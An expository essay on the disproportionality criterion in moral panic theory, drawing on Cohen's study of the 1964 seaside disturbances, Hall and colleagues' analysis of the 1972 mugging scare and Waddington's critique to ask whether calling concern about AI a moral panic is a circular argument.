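# The disproportionality criterion of moral panic theory and whether calling concern about AI excessive is circular

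## What a moral panic is and why proportion defines it

In sociology, a moral panic is an episode in which many people treat a condition or a group as a threat to their society's values and react more strongly than the threat warrants. British sociologists of deviance (behaviour that breaks a society's rules) brought the term into use around 1970 to describe alarm over drug-taking and unruly youth. Journalists and politicians have since adopted it. The sociologist David Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, describes it as a stock reply in public arguments about risk, used to deflate other people's exaggerations. People now give the same reply to worry about artificial intelligence (AI).

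Here, "threat" means the harm that a condition does or may do, whatever people believe about it. "Reaction" means what people say, feel, spend and enact in response. Under the disproportionality criterion, a reaction counts as a moral panic only if it exceeds what the threat warrants. Most disputes about moral panics are about this criterion.

### The seaside fights of 1964

Over the Easter weekend of 1964, groups of young people visited Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England. It was the coldest Easter Sunday for eighty years, trade was poor, and the visitors were bored. A rumour spread that cafés were refusing to serve some of them. A few groups scuffled on the pavements and threw stones, while others roared up and down on motorbikes and scooters. Some of the crowd smashed windows and wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. Police arrested ninety-seven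 people. On the Monday, every national newspaper except *The Times* carried a leading report on the events, and the *Daily Telegraph*'s headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". Similar weekends followed at other resorts, and the public came to know the young people as Mods, who rode scooters, and Rockers, who rode motorbikes.

In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Stanley Cohen (1972) studied the reaction to these weekends, at three levels, more than the fights themselves. He went to the resorts to learn what people did and said on the spot, and he watched, joined in and talked to those present. He used observation, interviews and published material to study the response of police, courts and officials. Finally, he examined how the story spread and changed in the press and broadcasting.

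Cohen then compared the newspapers' story with the record. Taken together, the papers reported that well-off gangs from London had invaded the coast on motorbikes and scooters to make trouble, and had attacked innocent holidaymakers and done expensive damage. Cohen found no structured gangs. Most of the young people had come by train or coach or had hitched a lift. The Clacton offenders had an average of fifteen shillings on them for the whole weekend. Of the twenty-four people the police finally charged there, about a tenth faced charges involving violence, and one of the other charges was for getting an ice cream worth sevenpence by fraud. Local authorities put the damage at £513 in Clacton and, at Whitsun a few weeks later, at £400 in Brighton, £250 in Margate and £100 in Bournemouth. The *Daily Express* wrote of "blood and violence" that Whitsun, but the recorded violence at Margate was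 little more than two stabbings and a man being dropped onto a flower bed.

Two stabbings matter, and the papers were right about some things, since twenty-three of the twenty-four people charged at Clacton had previous convictions. Cohen also acknowledged that the court figures missed some of the vandalism. Still, the gap between the newspaper story and the record was wide, and Cohen could measure much of it because the harm had already happened and someone had counted the arrests and added up the cost of the broken windows.

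Cohen drew a general description from this case. Every so often a condition, episode, person or group comes to be seen as a threat to a society's values and interests. The mass media present it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand against it, and recognised experts offer diagnoses and remedies. People find ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. The perceived threat then disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Some panics leave only a memory, while others change the law. Cohen called the people cast as villains "folk devils".

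### How excess got into the definition

The idea that the reaction is too great comes from the word "panic", not from that description. As Garland points out, Cohen did not spell out what he meant by "panic" but plainly had the ordinary sense in mind, which dictionaries define as sudden and excessive alarm.

Stuart Hall and his colleagues made the idea explicit six years later in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of the British alarm over "mugging", or street robbery, in 1972 and 1973. They reserved the term "moral panic" for cases that meet three conditions. The official reaction is "out of all proportion to the actual threat offered". Police chiefs, judges, politicians and editors see and describe the threat in nearly identical terms. And the media stress sudden increases and novelty beyond anything that "a sober, realistic appraisal could sustain". A researcher can establish the agreement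 among officials from speeches and newspapers alone. The other two conditions also require an estimate, or at least a judgement, of the danger itself. Hall's group supplied one by claiming, controversially, that street robberies had not increased.

The American sociologist Erich Goode and his Israeli colleague Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist in the first edition of their *Moral Panics* (1994). Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets out their five criteria:

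1. **Concern.** People worry more than before about the behaviour of some group and its consequences; opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying are the usual measures.
2. **Hostility.** They come to see the group as an enemy of respectable society.
3. **Consensus.** Across the society, or at least a sizeable part of it, people agree that the threat is real, serious and the group's doing.
4. **Disproportionality.** The concern is greater than it would be if it matched the objective harm.
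5. **Volatility.** The episode flares up quickly and dies down quickly.

Garland thinks the list leaves out two things that mattered to Cohen: the moral soul-searching in these episodes, and the feeling that the offence is a symptom of some wider decay ("it's not just this"). Even with his additions, disproportionality has a different role from the other items. Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote, in a sentence that Critcher quotes, that "the concept of moral panic rests on disproportionality".

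Suppose that the people living below a dam learn that its owner has skipped inspections for years. They are alarmed and furious with the owner, nearly all of them agree, and the episode ends within a month, once engineers have repaired the wall. Their reaction shows concern, hostility, consensus and volatility. Many people would call it a moral panic if the wall had been sound all along, but nobody would if the dam had been about to burst. The town behaves the same way in both cases, so a researcher could document four of the five criteria in full and still not know whether the episode was a moral panic.

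Concern can be excessive even when the threat is real. In the second edition of *Moral Panics*, Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) say that the satanic abuse of children in day-care centres never took place, whereas methamphetamine is a harmful drug about which the American media made inflated claims, such as "instant addiction". Both can be moral panics on their account. Cohen likewise writes, in his introduction to the 2002 edition of his book, that the label implies that people have exaggerated the extent and significance of something, not that nothing happened. They may have exaggerated it in itself, as better sources would show, or by comparison with more serious problems. These are different complaints, since a newspaper can report the number of deaths from a drug correctly and still give them fifty times the space it gives to deaths from drink.

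### A label that outsiders apply

Garland stresses that people in the middle of what others call a moral panic seldom call it one. The term nearly always comes from observers, who are judging that the people involved have lost their sense of proportion. Those people would reject the term because they think they are responding sensibly to something bad. Cohen noticed that people who raise an alarm have learned to expect the label, and now tend to add that this is *not* just a moral panic.

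People's denial that they are panicking is very weak evidence either way, because a frightened crowd and a well-informed one would both deny it. With many other descriptions of a person's state of mind, the person's own word is at least some evidence. An observer who wants to apply the label "moral panic" therefore needs other support for it.

Observers also choose when to apply the label, and Garland's example is the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In his reading, the response met all five criteria. Yet about six months after the attacks, when a journalist asked several specialists, including Goode, whether it was a moral panic, they took care not to call it one. Garland attributes this mainly to tact, because so many people had died, and partly to the fact that in early 2002 no one knew how large the danger was or whether more attacks would come. Books and articles using the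 label began to appear in the following years, when fear had receded.

An outsider's suspicion of panic can also be mistaken. The historian Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that one social menace after another was exaggerated, and he set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet. Instead he found a great deal of it, and in 2001 he wrote a book to raise public concern. Garland reads the case as a sign of how far the analyst's own moral judgement shapes the analysis. That may be so, but Jenkins also changed his mind after examining the threat.

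### What "concern about AI" covers

Some people who worry about AI fear that systems more capable than humans will escape human control, which could lead to human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers call this an existential risk. Others worry about harms that are happening now or will happen soon, such as employers replacing workers with software, scammers using cloned voices, and chatbots misleading the people who rely on them. Many people have both worries, and newspapers often mix the two in one article.

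A judgement of proportion has to treat these concerns separately. Lost jobs and successful frauds are realised harms, which someone can in principle count, as the damage at Clacton was counted. Extinction has not happened, so anyone estimating the size of that threat must reason about probabilities. The reactions also differ in who is worried, how much money they spend and what laws they want. So the concern could be excessive in one case and too small in the other. A person might think that the press blames AI for lay-offs that have ordinary causes and also that governments do far too little about loss of control. Another might hold the reverse, and a single verdict on "AI panic" could not express either position.

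The term "moral panic" may not fit concern about AI at all, whether or not that concern is excessive. In *Moral panics and disproportionality*, Goode (2008) finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and Cohen excluded the scares over mad cow disease and foot-and-mouth disease because they concerned a physical hazard more than anyone's wickedness. Fear of an AI system slipping out of control looks at first like fear of a hazard, while anger at the companies that build such systems, or at students who cheat with them, looks more like what Cohen studied. Garland warns against separating the two kinds of concern too sharply, since alarms about health and safety often become arguments about how people ought to live.

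Someone who calls concern about AI a moral panic usually means that the concern is greater than the threat from AI warrants. This charge of excess relies on the disproportionality criterion and does not require the other criteria for a moral panic.

### The objection

Sociologists have known for decades that the disproportionality criterion is the theory's weak point. Goode, who defends it and thinks researchers can measure the gap between harm and concern, reports that critics object to it more than to any other part of the theory. *Rethinking the Problem of Disproportion* (2024) ranks it as the field's greatest conceptual challenge in half a century. The Czech political scientist Ondřej Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici* ("Moral panic and its critics"), concludes that science cannot judge whether a reaction is proportionate. In stating the case against his own work, Cohen asked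 why sociologists simply assume that the reaction is too severe and what makes their view the correct one.

Applied to AI, the objection in its simplest form has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A reaction is a moral panic only if it is greater than the threat warrants.
2. Nobody can tell whether a reaction is greater than the threat warrants without a judgement of how large the threat is.
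3. How large the threat from advanced AI is happens to be the very thing that the worried and their critics disagree about.
4. Therefore, anyone who calls the worry a moral panic has already taken a side in that disagreement.
5. Therefore, the label gives no one a reason to take that side.

The premise about disagreement applies more to extinction than to lay-offs, where the two sides can at least look at the same employment figures.

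The objection is that critics of AI concern argue in a circle. An argument is circular when it uses its conclusion, openly or not, as a premise. Suppose a columnist writes that the danger from AI must be small because the people who fear it are caught up in a moral panic. A reader asks how the columnist knows that it is a panic and not a sensible fear. If the columnist answers that the danger is small, the argument assumes what it was supposed to show. The danger may well be small, since a circular argument can have a true conclusion, but the argument gives a reader who doubted that conclusion no reason to accept it.

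## The three things the criterion compares

Anyone who calls a reaction excessive is comparing it with the reaction that would have been right. The comparison takes a measure of the reaction, R, a measure of the threat, T, and a rule for how much reaction a threat of a given size warrants. That rule is the standard of proportion, S, and S(T) is the reaction it gives for a threat of size T. A verdict of disproportion therefore has the form

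R > S(T).

A reaction cannot be compared directly with a threat because the two come in different units, though people usually leave S out and talk as if it could. The reaction to a crime wave may take the form of years in prison or columns of newsprint, while the crime wave itself consists of victims. Goode reports that some critics of moral panic theory conclude that the comparison is one of apples and oranges. But a diner who calls a meal overpriced also compares unlike things, money and food, by using some idea of what such a meal should cost. S is the equivalent idea of how strong a reaction to a given threat should be. It may be vague, and two people may hold different versions of it, but without some version nobody could call a reaction too great or too small.

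The British alarm about mugging is a good example of how the inputs are used, because Hall, Critcher and colleagues (1978) set out the crime figures behind their conclusion in *Policing the Crisis*, and a critic later disputed both the figures and the reasoning.

### The reaction

Hall and colleagues begin with the killing of Arthur Hills, an elderly widower stabbed near Waterloo Station in London on 15 August 1972, apparently during an attempted robbery. A police officer called it "a mugging gone wrong", borrowing an American word, and the *Daily Mirror* presented mugging as a frightening new kind of crime. Press coverage peaked that autumn and had almost stopped by the following July. Judges made three years' imprisonment the normal sentence for robbery with some force, even for teenagers, and many admitted that this had no precedent. In March 1973 a court sentenced three youths from Handsworth,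 in Birmingham, for robbing and badly injuring a man on his way home from a pub. One got twenty years' detention and the others ten each. Police forces formed anti-mugging squads, and some councils sent patrols with radios and guard dogs into their parks. In a *Daily Mail* poll of November 1972, 90 per cent of respondents wanted tougher punishments and 70 per cent wanted more urgency from the government.

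No single number measures all of this reaction. Cohen asks whether an analyst should look at a reaction's intensity, duration or extent. The mugging scare was intense in the courts and widespread in the poll, but it lasted only about thirteen months in the newspapers. A researcher could also add up police spending or years of imprisonment, and each measure might lead to a different conclusion. The poll is probably the weakest measure, because a person can calmly want longer sentences.

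The people reacting also differed. A judge who passes a twenty-year sentence, an editor who puts it on the front page and a pensioner who stops going out after dark have each reacted differently, and one may have overreacted while the others did not.

If the question is whether alarm about mugging was excessive, R should include only what the alarm added, not what would have happened anyway. Research that Hall and colleagues cite found that the number of prisoners serving fixed terms of seven years or more had roughly doubled between 1960 and 1967, well before anyone in Britain was talking about muggers. Some of the severe sentencing of 1972 probably continued that trend.

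### The threat

T can be a count of harm already done or an estimate of harm to come. Even the count can be difficult to make. British law had no offence called mugging, and the Home Secretary, Robert Carr, told a member of Parliament in October 1972 that the word had no agreed definition. He gave the figures for robbery and assault with intent to rob instead, according to Hansard (1972), the official record of Parliament. The Metropolitan Police had recorded 2,727 such offences in 1971 and 1,561 in the first six months of 1972, an annual rate about 14 per cent higher. A later answer in Hansard, covering both of London's police forces, gave 2,785 for 1971 and 3,228 for 1972, a rise of 16 per cent. In Liverpool and Bootle, according to Hansard, the number rose 72 per cent, from 567 to 976. A newspaper could therefore have described the growth of street robbery as moderate or alarming, depending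 on the city.

Recorded crime also differs from actual crime. Victims do not report everything, and Hall and colleagues point out that a scare makes the public report more and the police look harder for crime. The reaction can then raise the figures that people use to justify it.

A count of robberies also treats them all as equal. In December 1968 four youths attacked a Conservative member of Parliament in Hyde Park, kicked him in the face and ribs, and took £9 and a gold watch. The loss of the money was surely the smallest part of the harm. Robbery also does moral injury, because one person terrorises and humiliates another, and many people would say that a society where this happens often has lost something more than the injuries and stolen property add up to. Garland gives this as a reason why disputes about proportion are so hard to settle, since people are arguing about a perceived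 moral danger as well as the number of muggings.

Moral injury belongs in T, within limits. T includes the wrong done to the victim and the fear of someone whose neighbour has been robbed, at least where that fear is realistic. Fear produced by an inflated headline belongs in R. If the fear and outrage that newspapers stir up also counted as harm done by muggers, every increase in the reaction would enlarge the threat, and a panic could be used to justify itself.

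Harm to come needs a different measure. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possibilities:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

Suppose a dam has a one in a thousand chance of failing in any year, and a failure would kill 5,000 people. The expected harm is five deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody dies. An inspector who counted only past deaths would estimate the threat as zero until the dam failed.

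Much of the reaction to mugging concerned expected harm. The *Mirror* warned that "slowly mugging is coming to Britain", with American cities in mind, and judges defended their sentences as a way to deter future robberies. Past counts are relevant to such fears only as evidence of the trend. Muggings in London fell by 20.7 per cent in 1973, then rose by 18.7 per cent in 1974 and 35.9 per cent in 1975, to about 28 per cent above the 1972 level. In *Mugging as a Social Problem*, a study of more than a thousand London muggings, Pratt (1980) reported that the frequency of mugging was doubling every four to five years.

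So the people who expected more muggings were right. That does not show that their fear was reasonable in 1972, since even a careless forecast can come true. Whether it was reasonable depends on what the evidence supported at the time. In the autumn of 1972, that evidence included Carr's rise of about 14 per cent. The most famous statistic of the affair, a rise of 129 per cent in London muggings over four years, reached the headlines only in March 1973, months after press coverage had peaked.

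If the squads and the sentences caused the fall in 1973, the low count for that year is a sign that the reaction worked and should not be cited as proof that it was unnecessary. T therefore has to be the harm that would have occurred without the additional reaction, which nobody can observe directly. Hall and colleagues also raise the possibility that the police had begun to classify some muggings as pickpocketing, in which case part of the fall reflects a change in recording.

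A count of frauds committed with AI-cloned voices would have the same problems as the robbery figures: definitions, under-reporting, and publicity that changes what people report. For human extinction, the count will be zero as long as anyone is alive to make it, so T can only be expected harm. Someone who argues that fear of extinction is excessive because AI has not wiped anyone out is, like the inspector at the dam, judging the risk by the harm so far.

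### The standard of proportion

In April 1973 newspapers reported that muggings in London had reached four a day. In a city of more than seven million, that is about one mugging a year for every 5,000 residents. One reader might see this rate as a reason for special squads and another as a reason to relax. More counting would not settle their disagreement, because they differ about how much risk of robbery a city should tolerate.

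Garland points out that anyone who judges a reaction excessive has some idea of what a well-judged reaction would have been, but analysts rarely state or defend that idea. He also notes that the sociology of moral reaction has terms for reacting too much and too little but has never developed a category for reacting by about the right amount.

There are several standards for judging whether a response is excessive, and they lead to different conclusions about mugging. Many people think that a punishment should fit the crime. On that view, the number of other robberies is irrelevant. A boy who robs a stranger deserves the same sentence whether robbery is rare or common, and a judge who adds two years because robbery is spreading punishes him for what other people have done. Someone with this standard could accept every claim the newspapers made about a crime wave and still find the exemplary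 sentences excessive.

Others would say that a measure is warranted if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm and cost it brings. By that test, evidence about deterrence matters more here than evidence about crime rates. Hall and colleagues cite two Home Office researchers, Baxter and Nuttall, who looked for an effect of the Handsworth sentences on reported robberies and did not find the expected one in any of the police areas they studied. If this finding is right, the sentences failed as deterrents, and a larger threat would not have justified them on that ground. They did keep three offenders off the streets for years, so a defender could argue that this benefit outweighed the harm and cost.

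A third approach is to check whether reactions are consistent. Goode calls a reaction disproportionate when it exceeds the reaction to activities that do as much harm or more, as when Americans in the 1960s feared LSD far more than alcohol. This test does not require anyone to say how much concern a given amount of harm deserves in absolute terms. But it shows only that the two reactions are inconsistent. Americans may have worried too much about LSD, too little about alcohol, or both, and deciding which requires a judgment about the right level of concern.

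Robbery statistics cannot determine which of these standards to adopt. No single standard suits every part of a reaction either, since desert clearly matters to a prison sentence but has very little bearing on the length of a newspaper article. "The reaction to mugging was out of proportion" is therefore short for a longer statement that names a part of the reaction, a measure of the threat and a standard. The short version can hide that the speaker has never specified these three things.

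### How the verdict on mugging was reached

Hall and colleagues began their 1978 study with what they called an "equation of concern". Politicians, police chiefs and editors said that violent crime was rising fast and that the courts had gone soft, and they concluded that only tougher sentences would help. The researchers checked each part of the equation against the statistics.

Crime as a whole had been rising for most of the century. It grew by about 10 per cent a year from 1955 to 1965 and by about 5 per cent a year from 1966 to 1972, so the fastest growth was already over. Crimes of violence rose by 61.9 per cent between 1967 and 1971, a figure that Carr's predecessor, Reginald Maudling, quoted with concern, but they had risen by 68 per cent between 1957 and 1961. Robberies rose by 354 per cent in the ten years to 1965 and by about 98 per cent in the seven years to 1972. Divided by the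 number of years, those rises average 35 and 14 per cent a year. By the same method, the notorious 129 per cent rise in London muggings over four years averages 32 per cent a year, slightly below the earlier average for robbery.

The evidence did not support the charge of softness either. Sir Robert Mark, the head of the Metropolitan Police, assumed that juries acquitted about half of the defendants who pleaded not guilty, but the records of one firm of London solicitors showed a steady acquittal rate of about 31 per cent. Long sentences had also become more common since 1960.

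From this, Hall and colleagues concluded that the mugging situation was "certainly no worse" in 1972 than in 1955–65, and that the statistics could not explain the severity of the reaction. They called that reaction out of all proportion to the threat.

*Policing the Crisis* (1978) says that the number of muggings "may indeed have gone up" and that it is virtually impossible to tell, although Critcher, one of its co-authors, later summarised the book as saying that muggings had stayed level. Two other co-authors, Jefferson and Clarke, had written in *Down These Mean Streets* (1973) that they believed muggings had increased in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They attributed the rise to worsening inequality in schooling, work, income and housing, which racism made harsher for young West Indians. So at least some of the group thought both that the problem was growing and that the country had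 panicked about it. These beliefs are compatible only if the reaction grew more than the problem did, and showing that the increase was not record-breaking is not enough to establish this.

The argument also has a gap that better statistics would not fill. Suppose that robbery grew just as fast around 1960 as around 1972, but the public reacted calmly the first time and furiously the second. Something other than the growth of robbery must then have shaped the reaction, and most of *Policing the Crisis* is an attempt to explain what it was. But the comparison does not show whether people were too angry in 1972 or too complacent in 1960. Hall and colleagues concluded that the reaction was excessive because the figures did not explain it, without giving a standard for how strong a reaction should have been.

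### Waddington's critique

In *Mugging as a moral panic: a question of proportion* (1986), the criminologist Peter Waddington attacked the study's verdict, arguing that the study had misread its statistics and had no criterion of proportion.

Waddington's statistical complaint is that Hall's group confused percentage increases with absolute increases. If a town has 100 robberies one year, 200 the next and 300 the year after, the percentage increase falls from 100 to 50, but the number of robberies still rises by 100 each year. The percentage increase can fall even when the absolute increase is growing. In his view, the evidence supports the conclusion that the crime problem had become dramatically worse, which is the opposite of what Hall's group concluded.

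The percentages in *Policing the Crisis* show that the rise in robberies can appear to slow down or speed up depending on whether it is measured as a percentage or as a number of robberies. If the number of robberies in 1955 is set at 100, a rise of 354 per cent brings it to 454 in 1965, and a further 98 per cent brings it to about 899 in 1972. The number rose by an average of 35 a year in the earlier period and 64 a year in the later one. The average yearly percentage rise fell by more than half, while the average yearly number of additional robberies nearly doubled.

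The averages have another flaw, which is separate from Waddington's point. Dividing a total rise by the number of years ignores compounding, and the distortion grows with the length of the period. A sum that grows by 10 per cent a year for ten years rises by 159 per cent in all, and dividing by ten would suggest a rate of nearly 16 per cent. The method therefore exaggerates growth over the ten years to 1965 more than growth over the four years to 1972. Compound rates look like this:

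| Offence and period | Total rise | Simple yearly average | Compound yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robberies, 1955–65 | 354% | 35% | 16% |
| Robberies, 1965–72 | 98% | 14% | 10% |
| London muggings, 1968–72 | 129% | 32% | 23% |

Robbery in general still grew more slowly after 1965 than before. But London muggings were growing faster than robbery had in the earlier decade, rather than slightly more slowly.

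None of these numbers is firm. Maudling told Parliament in June 1972 that the Theft Act of 1968 had made robbery figures from 1969 onwards impossible to compare directly with earlier ones (Hansard, 1972). That weakens the 98 per cent figure and anything calculated from it, including the index above. The police had worked out the mugging figures for 1968 in retrospect, and Hall and colleagues could not reproduce them despite trying many combinations of the published categories. They also acknowledged that another researcher had found much smaller increases by starting in 1948 instead of 1955. Recorded crime had been falling shortly before 1955, so counting from that low point makes the following decade look exceptionally bad. If the earlier increases were smaller, the rise in 1972 would stand out more.

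Waddington has the stronger argument about the size of the threat. The harm depends on the number of robberies, which was still rising from a much higher level even though the percentage rise had slowed. The claim that things were "certainly no worse" is therefore wrong. This does not affect the finding that mugging was an old crime under a new name. In 1863 the *Cornhill Magazine* was already describing a near-panic over street robbery, after an outbreak of "garrotting", in which robbers choked their victims.

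This criticism concerns T alone. If it is correct, S(T) was higher than Hall's group supposed, so the gap between R and S(T) was smaller or did not exist. A defender could in principle answer it with better figures.

The complaint about the missing criterion concerns S, and no figures would resolve it. Waddington argued that without a criterion of proportion, nobody can distinguish a moral panic from the "sober, realistic appraisal" that Hall's group contrasted with it. *Policing the Crisis* does not specify what a proportionate response to mugging would have been, such as two years in prison instead of three, or half as many headlines. Garland reads Waddington as disputing the book's judgement about the right moral response to violence and to the suffering of victims.

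Waddington explored the difficulty using the case of racial attacks. Many sociologists who thought the country was making too much of mugging would have said it was making too little of racist violence. They may well have been right about both, but they would have needed a rule to explain why racist violence deserved more alarm than it got and mugging less, and they could not have got that rule from a count of incidents.

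The dispute casts little doubt on the reaction R, since both sides could agree on what the judges, the police and the newspapers had done.

### What defenders can say

Hall and colleagues anticipated part of the attack on their statistics. They said they wanted to examine the simple figures that people had used to justify the reaction, not to find the best way of calculating increases in crime. This is a fair reply to one charge. The press had claimed that mugging was new and that its rise was sudden and dramatic, and a comparison with earlier growth rates, properly calculated, is a sensible test of that. But it tests what people said about the threat, not whether they punished too harshly.

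Cohen's defence also shows that a description of a threat can be exaggerated, but not how large a response the threat justifies. He imagines that researchers have established how many asylum seekers make false claims, and that about 200 a year succeed. Talk of a country "flooded" with bogus asylum seekers would then, he says, surely be out of proportion. He is right, and the judgement needs hardly any theory of value because it only compares a description of the threat with the threat itself. But deciding how many immigration officers those 200 cases justify would require a standard of proportion. Cohen concedes much of this when he writes that one can judge a panic only with a prior commitment to goals such as social justice or human rights.

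Goode replies that Waddington and later critics contradict themselves by saying both that disproportion is impossible to measure and that the public was responding rationally to a real danger. If nobody can compare concern with threat, nobody can judge them well matched either. This argument is sound against anyone who makes both claims, but it is weaker against the two complaints about mugging taken by themselves. A person can hold that robbery had become much worse, and that Hall's group never said what response would have been right, without claiming that the actual response was right.

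Critcher's position is more modest. He treats the models of moral panic as tools for beginning an analysis and argues that assessing claims about social problems is a core task of social science, even though it is difficult. This is a reason to keep trying to measure T, but it does not provide S.

Another defence changes what the reaction is compared with. The criminologist Jock Young suggested to Garland that analysts of moral panics see the reaction as proportionate to people's underlying anxieties instead of to the behaviour they condemn. This fits *Policing the Crisis*, where mugging stands for fears about race, youth and the breakdown of order. On this reading, the public was worried about something else and blamed muggers, so its reaction was misdirected rather than too large. The analyst would then have to show that the anxieties existed and drove the response. Paul Rock, another criminologist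 Garland cites, remarks that these anxieties are as hard to establish and evaluate as the threat was.

### Where measurement stops

Some writers would give up on T altogether. The cultural critic Simon Watney held that sociologists who call a reaction disproportionate are always comparing it with their own picture of the world, not with the world itself. Garland rejects this for empirical matters, where he thinks researchers can get fairly reliable answers about how often people do something, how much damage results and even how large a risk is. He more or less accepts it for moral matters, where he thinks differing judgements are largely unavoidable. An analyst who says the public condemned something too strongly is taking a side on how bad it was, and being a sociologist gives the analyst no special authority to do so.

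R can mostly be measured. So can T, apart from moral injury, although measurements of expected harm may be very poor. S is entirely a matter of judgement. Disagreements about a panic may therefore need to be resolved in different ways. Two people who share a standard but disagree about whether robberies doubled or stayed flat need better crime figures. If they accept the same figures, but one would imprison a first offender for three years and the other would give him probation, they need to argue about punishment, because more figures won't settle the disagreement.

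The same holds for AI. Two people might both put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred, yet one thinks this risk justifies halting development of the most capable systems and the other thinks it justifies funding more safety research. The second may well call the first hysterical, but they agree about the threat and disagree about how much a society should give up to avoid an unlikely disaster. Two others might both favour a halt if the chance were one in ten, and disagree only because one of them thinks it is one in ten thousand. Someone who heard all four arguing about whether concern about AI had gone too far could easily think they were having a single dispute.

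Someone who says the world is doing too little about AI asserts that R < S(T), and has to supply the same three inputs as someone who says it is doing too much.

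## When a verdict of disproportion is circular and when it is not

Calling a reaction disproportionate requires an estimate of the threat, T. The verdict is circular only if the estimate of T depends on having already judged the reaction excessive.

Suppose that people in a small town come to believe that a factory has put lead in their drinking water. They march on the council and shout at the factory's owner in the street. Four onlookers comment:

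- "A laboratory tested the water in forty houses and found almost no lead, so this is a moral panic."
- "If there is no lead in the water, this is a moral panic."
- "This is a moral panic, and what we need to explain is why the town has turned on the owner."
- "This is obviously a moral panic, so the water is probably fine."

The onlooker who cites the laboratory draws the label as a conclusion from the test results. This argument is not circular, because the tests would have given the same results if nobody had protested. It still needs a standard of proportion, but with almost no lead in the water, the protest is disproportionate by nearly any standard.

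The onlooker who says "if" makes no claim about the water, so the protesters could fully agree and go on protesting. Such a conditional claim is harmless, but it settles nothing until someone tests the water, and it becomes misleading when people repeat it without the "if".

The onlooker who wants to explain the town's anger has skipped the test and relies on the unstated premise that the water is clean. The last onlooker goes further and offers the label as evidence that the water is clean, just as the columnist inferred from the panic about AI that AI is not very dangerous. Both arguments fail, for related reasons.

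### Evidence that does not depend on the verdict

The British alarm about violent videos in 1993, which Cohen describes in his 2002 introduction, is an example of the label as a conclusion. Two ten-year-old boys had abducted and killed a two-year-old, James Bulger, near Liverpool. The trial judge remarked that violent films might be part of the explanation, and a story spread that the last video rented by one boy's father was the horror film *Child's Play 3*. *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos, and Scotland's largest video chain burned its copies. Four months later a senior police inspector revealed that officers had checked the family homes and the rental lists and found no sign that anyone in the families had watched *Child's Play* or anything like it.

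The rental lists would have been the same whether or not anyone had burned a tape, so a critic could use them to show that this part of the alarm had no basis without first assuming that the public was panicking. The lists did not show that violent films are harmless, or that people were wrong to be horrified by the killing.

Some figures only look independent. Cohen also describes the abuse of children in British residential homes, whose complaints to senior staff, officials and politicians met disbelief and a cover-up. The authorities upheld few complaints, partly because they had decided not to believe the children. Anyone who counted only the upheld complaints might have concluded that the worry was exaggerated. In the same way, if the town's doctors sent patients home because they thought everyone was hysterical about lead, a low number of diagnosed poisonings would be no evidence that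 the water was safe.

### The hidden premise

The hidden premise is easy to miss because it is part of the meaning of the word "panic". David, Rohloff and colleagues write in *The Idea of Moral Panic* that Cohen has long been uneasy about the word because it implies an irrational reaction, which a researcher rejects "in the very act of labelling it such". They suggest this may be one reason some researchers hesitate to speak of a moral panic about bankers after the crash of 2008, or about climate change. Those researchers regard the problem as real and the anxiety as justified, so they do not apply the label.

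That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it means that researchers who apply the label are often restating an estimate of the threat that they already had. The estimate may be correct and based on excellent grounds, but a reader who doubts it needs to know those grounds, which the label does not provide.

According to David and colleagues, some writers abandoned the idea of moral panic after Waddington's critique, while others revised it so that a moral panic need not be irrational or disproportionate. Cohen writes of "good" moral panics and says he would like to encourage something of the kind about torture and political massacres. Critcher considers a good moral panic a contradiction in terms.

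Under a revised definition like this, someone can call the town's protest a moral panic without assuming anything about the water. The label is then no longer circular, but it also no longer implies that the reaction is excessive, because a moral panic can now be fully justified. A writer who shows that concern about AI is a moral panic in this sense, and then dismisses it as overblown, has switched definitions mid-argument.

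### Loud alarm as evidence

The onlooker has observed only that the alarm is loud, and would already need to know about the water to know that the alarm is also excessive. The onlooker might defend the inference that the water is probably fine by saying that shouting and heavy newspaper coverage are how panics look, and that panics are usually about very little. That argument depends on whether loud alarm, by itself, is a sign of a small threat.

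Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives a way to check. Imagine 100 towns with rumours about their water. The danger is large in 20 of them and small in 80, so someone who knows only this should give any one town a 20 per cent probability of a large danger. Suppose half the towns in each group protest loudly, whatever the state of their water. That makes 50 protesting towns, 10 with a large danger and 40 with a small one. The share with a large danger is still 20 per cent, so hearing that a town is protesting should not change anyone's estimate.

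The theorem expresses the same calculation in general terms. Writing P(large | alarm) for the probability that the danger is large given that there is loud alarm, it states that

P(large | alarm) = P(alarm | large) × P(large) ÷ [P(alarm | large) × P(large) + P(alarm | small) × P(small)].

With the figures above, this is 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. The result would be the same if 90 per cent of towns protested, or 5 per cent, as long as the rate did not depend on the danger. If the rates differ, the alarm becomes evidence:

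| Chance of loud alarm if the danger is large | Chance of loud alarm if the danger is small | Loud towns in large danger | Loud towns in small danger | Probability of large danger, given alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 90% | 45% | 18 | 36 | 33% |
| 25% | 50% | 5 | 40 | 11% |

Alarm lowers the probability of a large danger only in the bottom row, where people are more likely to raise an outcry over a small danger than over a large one. Anyone who uses the label as evidence against a large danger needs a reason to think that people react this way.

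Moral panic theory does not supply one. Cohen calls the lack of fit between a condition and the reaction to it "normal and obvious", and Garland writes that the extent of a problem usually bears little relation to the reaction. If so, the top row is the best guess. Cohen gives examples of both strong and weak reactions. Very few children kill other children, and the number was not rising, yet the Bulger murder set off a ferocious panic. Two months later, a group of white youths in South London murdered Stephen Lawrence, a black eighteen-year-old. A judicial inquiry eventually found institutional racism in the police, but the reaction never became a full moral panic. Cohen attributes this to the police being unsuitable villains and to much of the public not identifying with the victim. The choice of villain and victim can therefore intensify a reaction even when the problem is no more serious.

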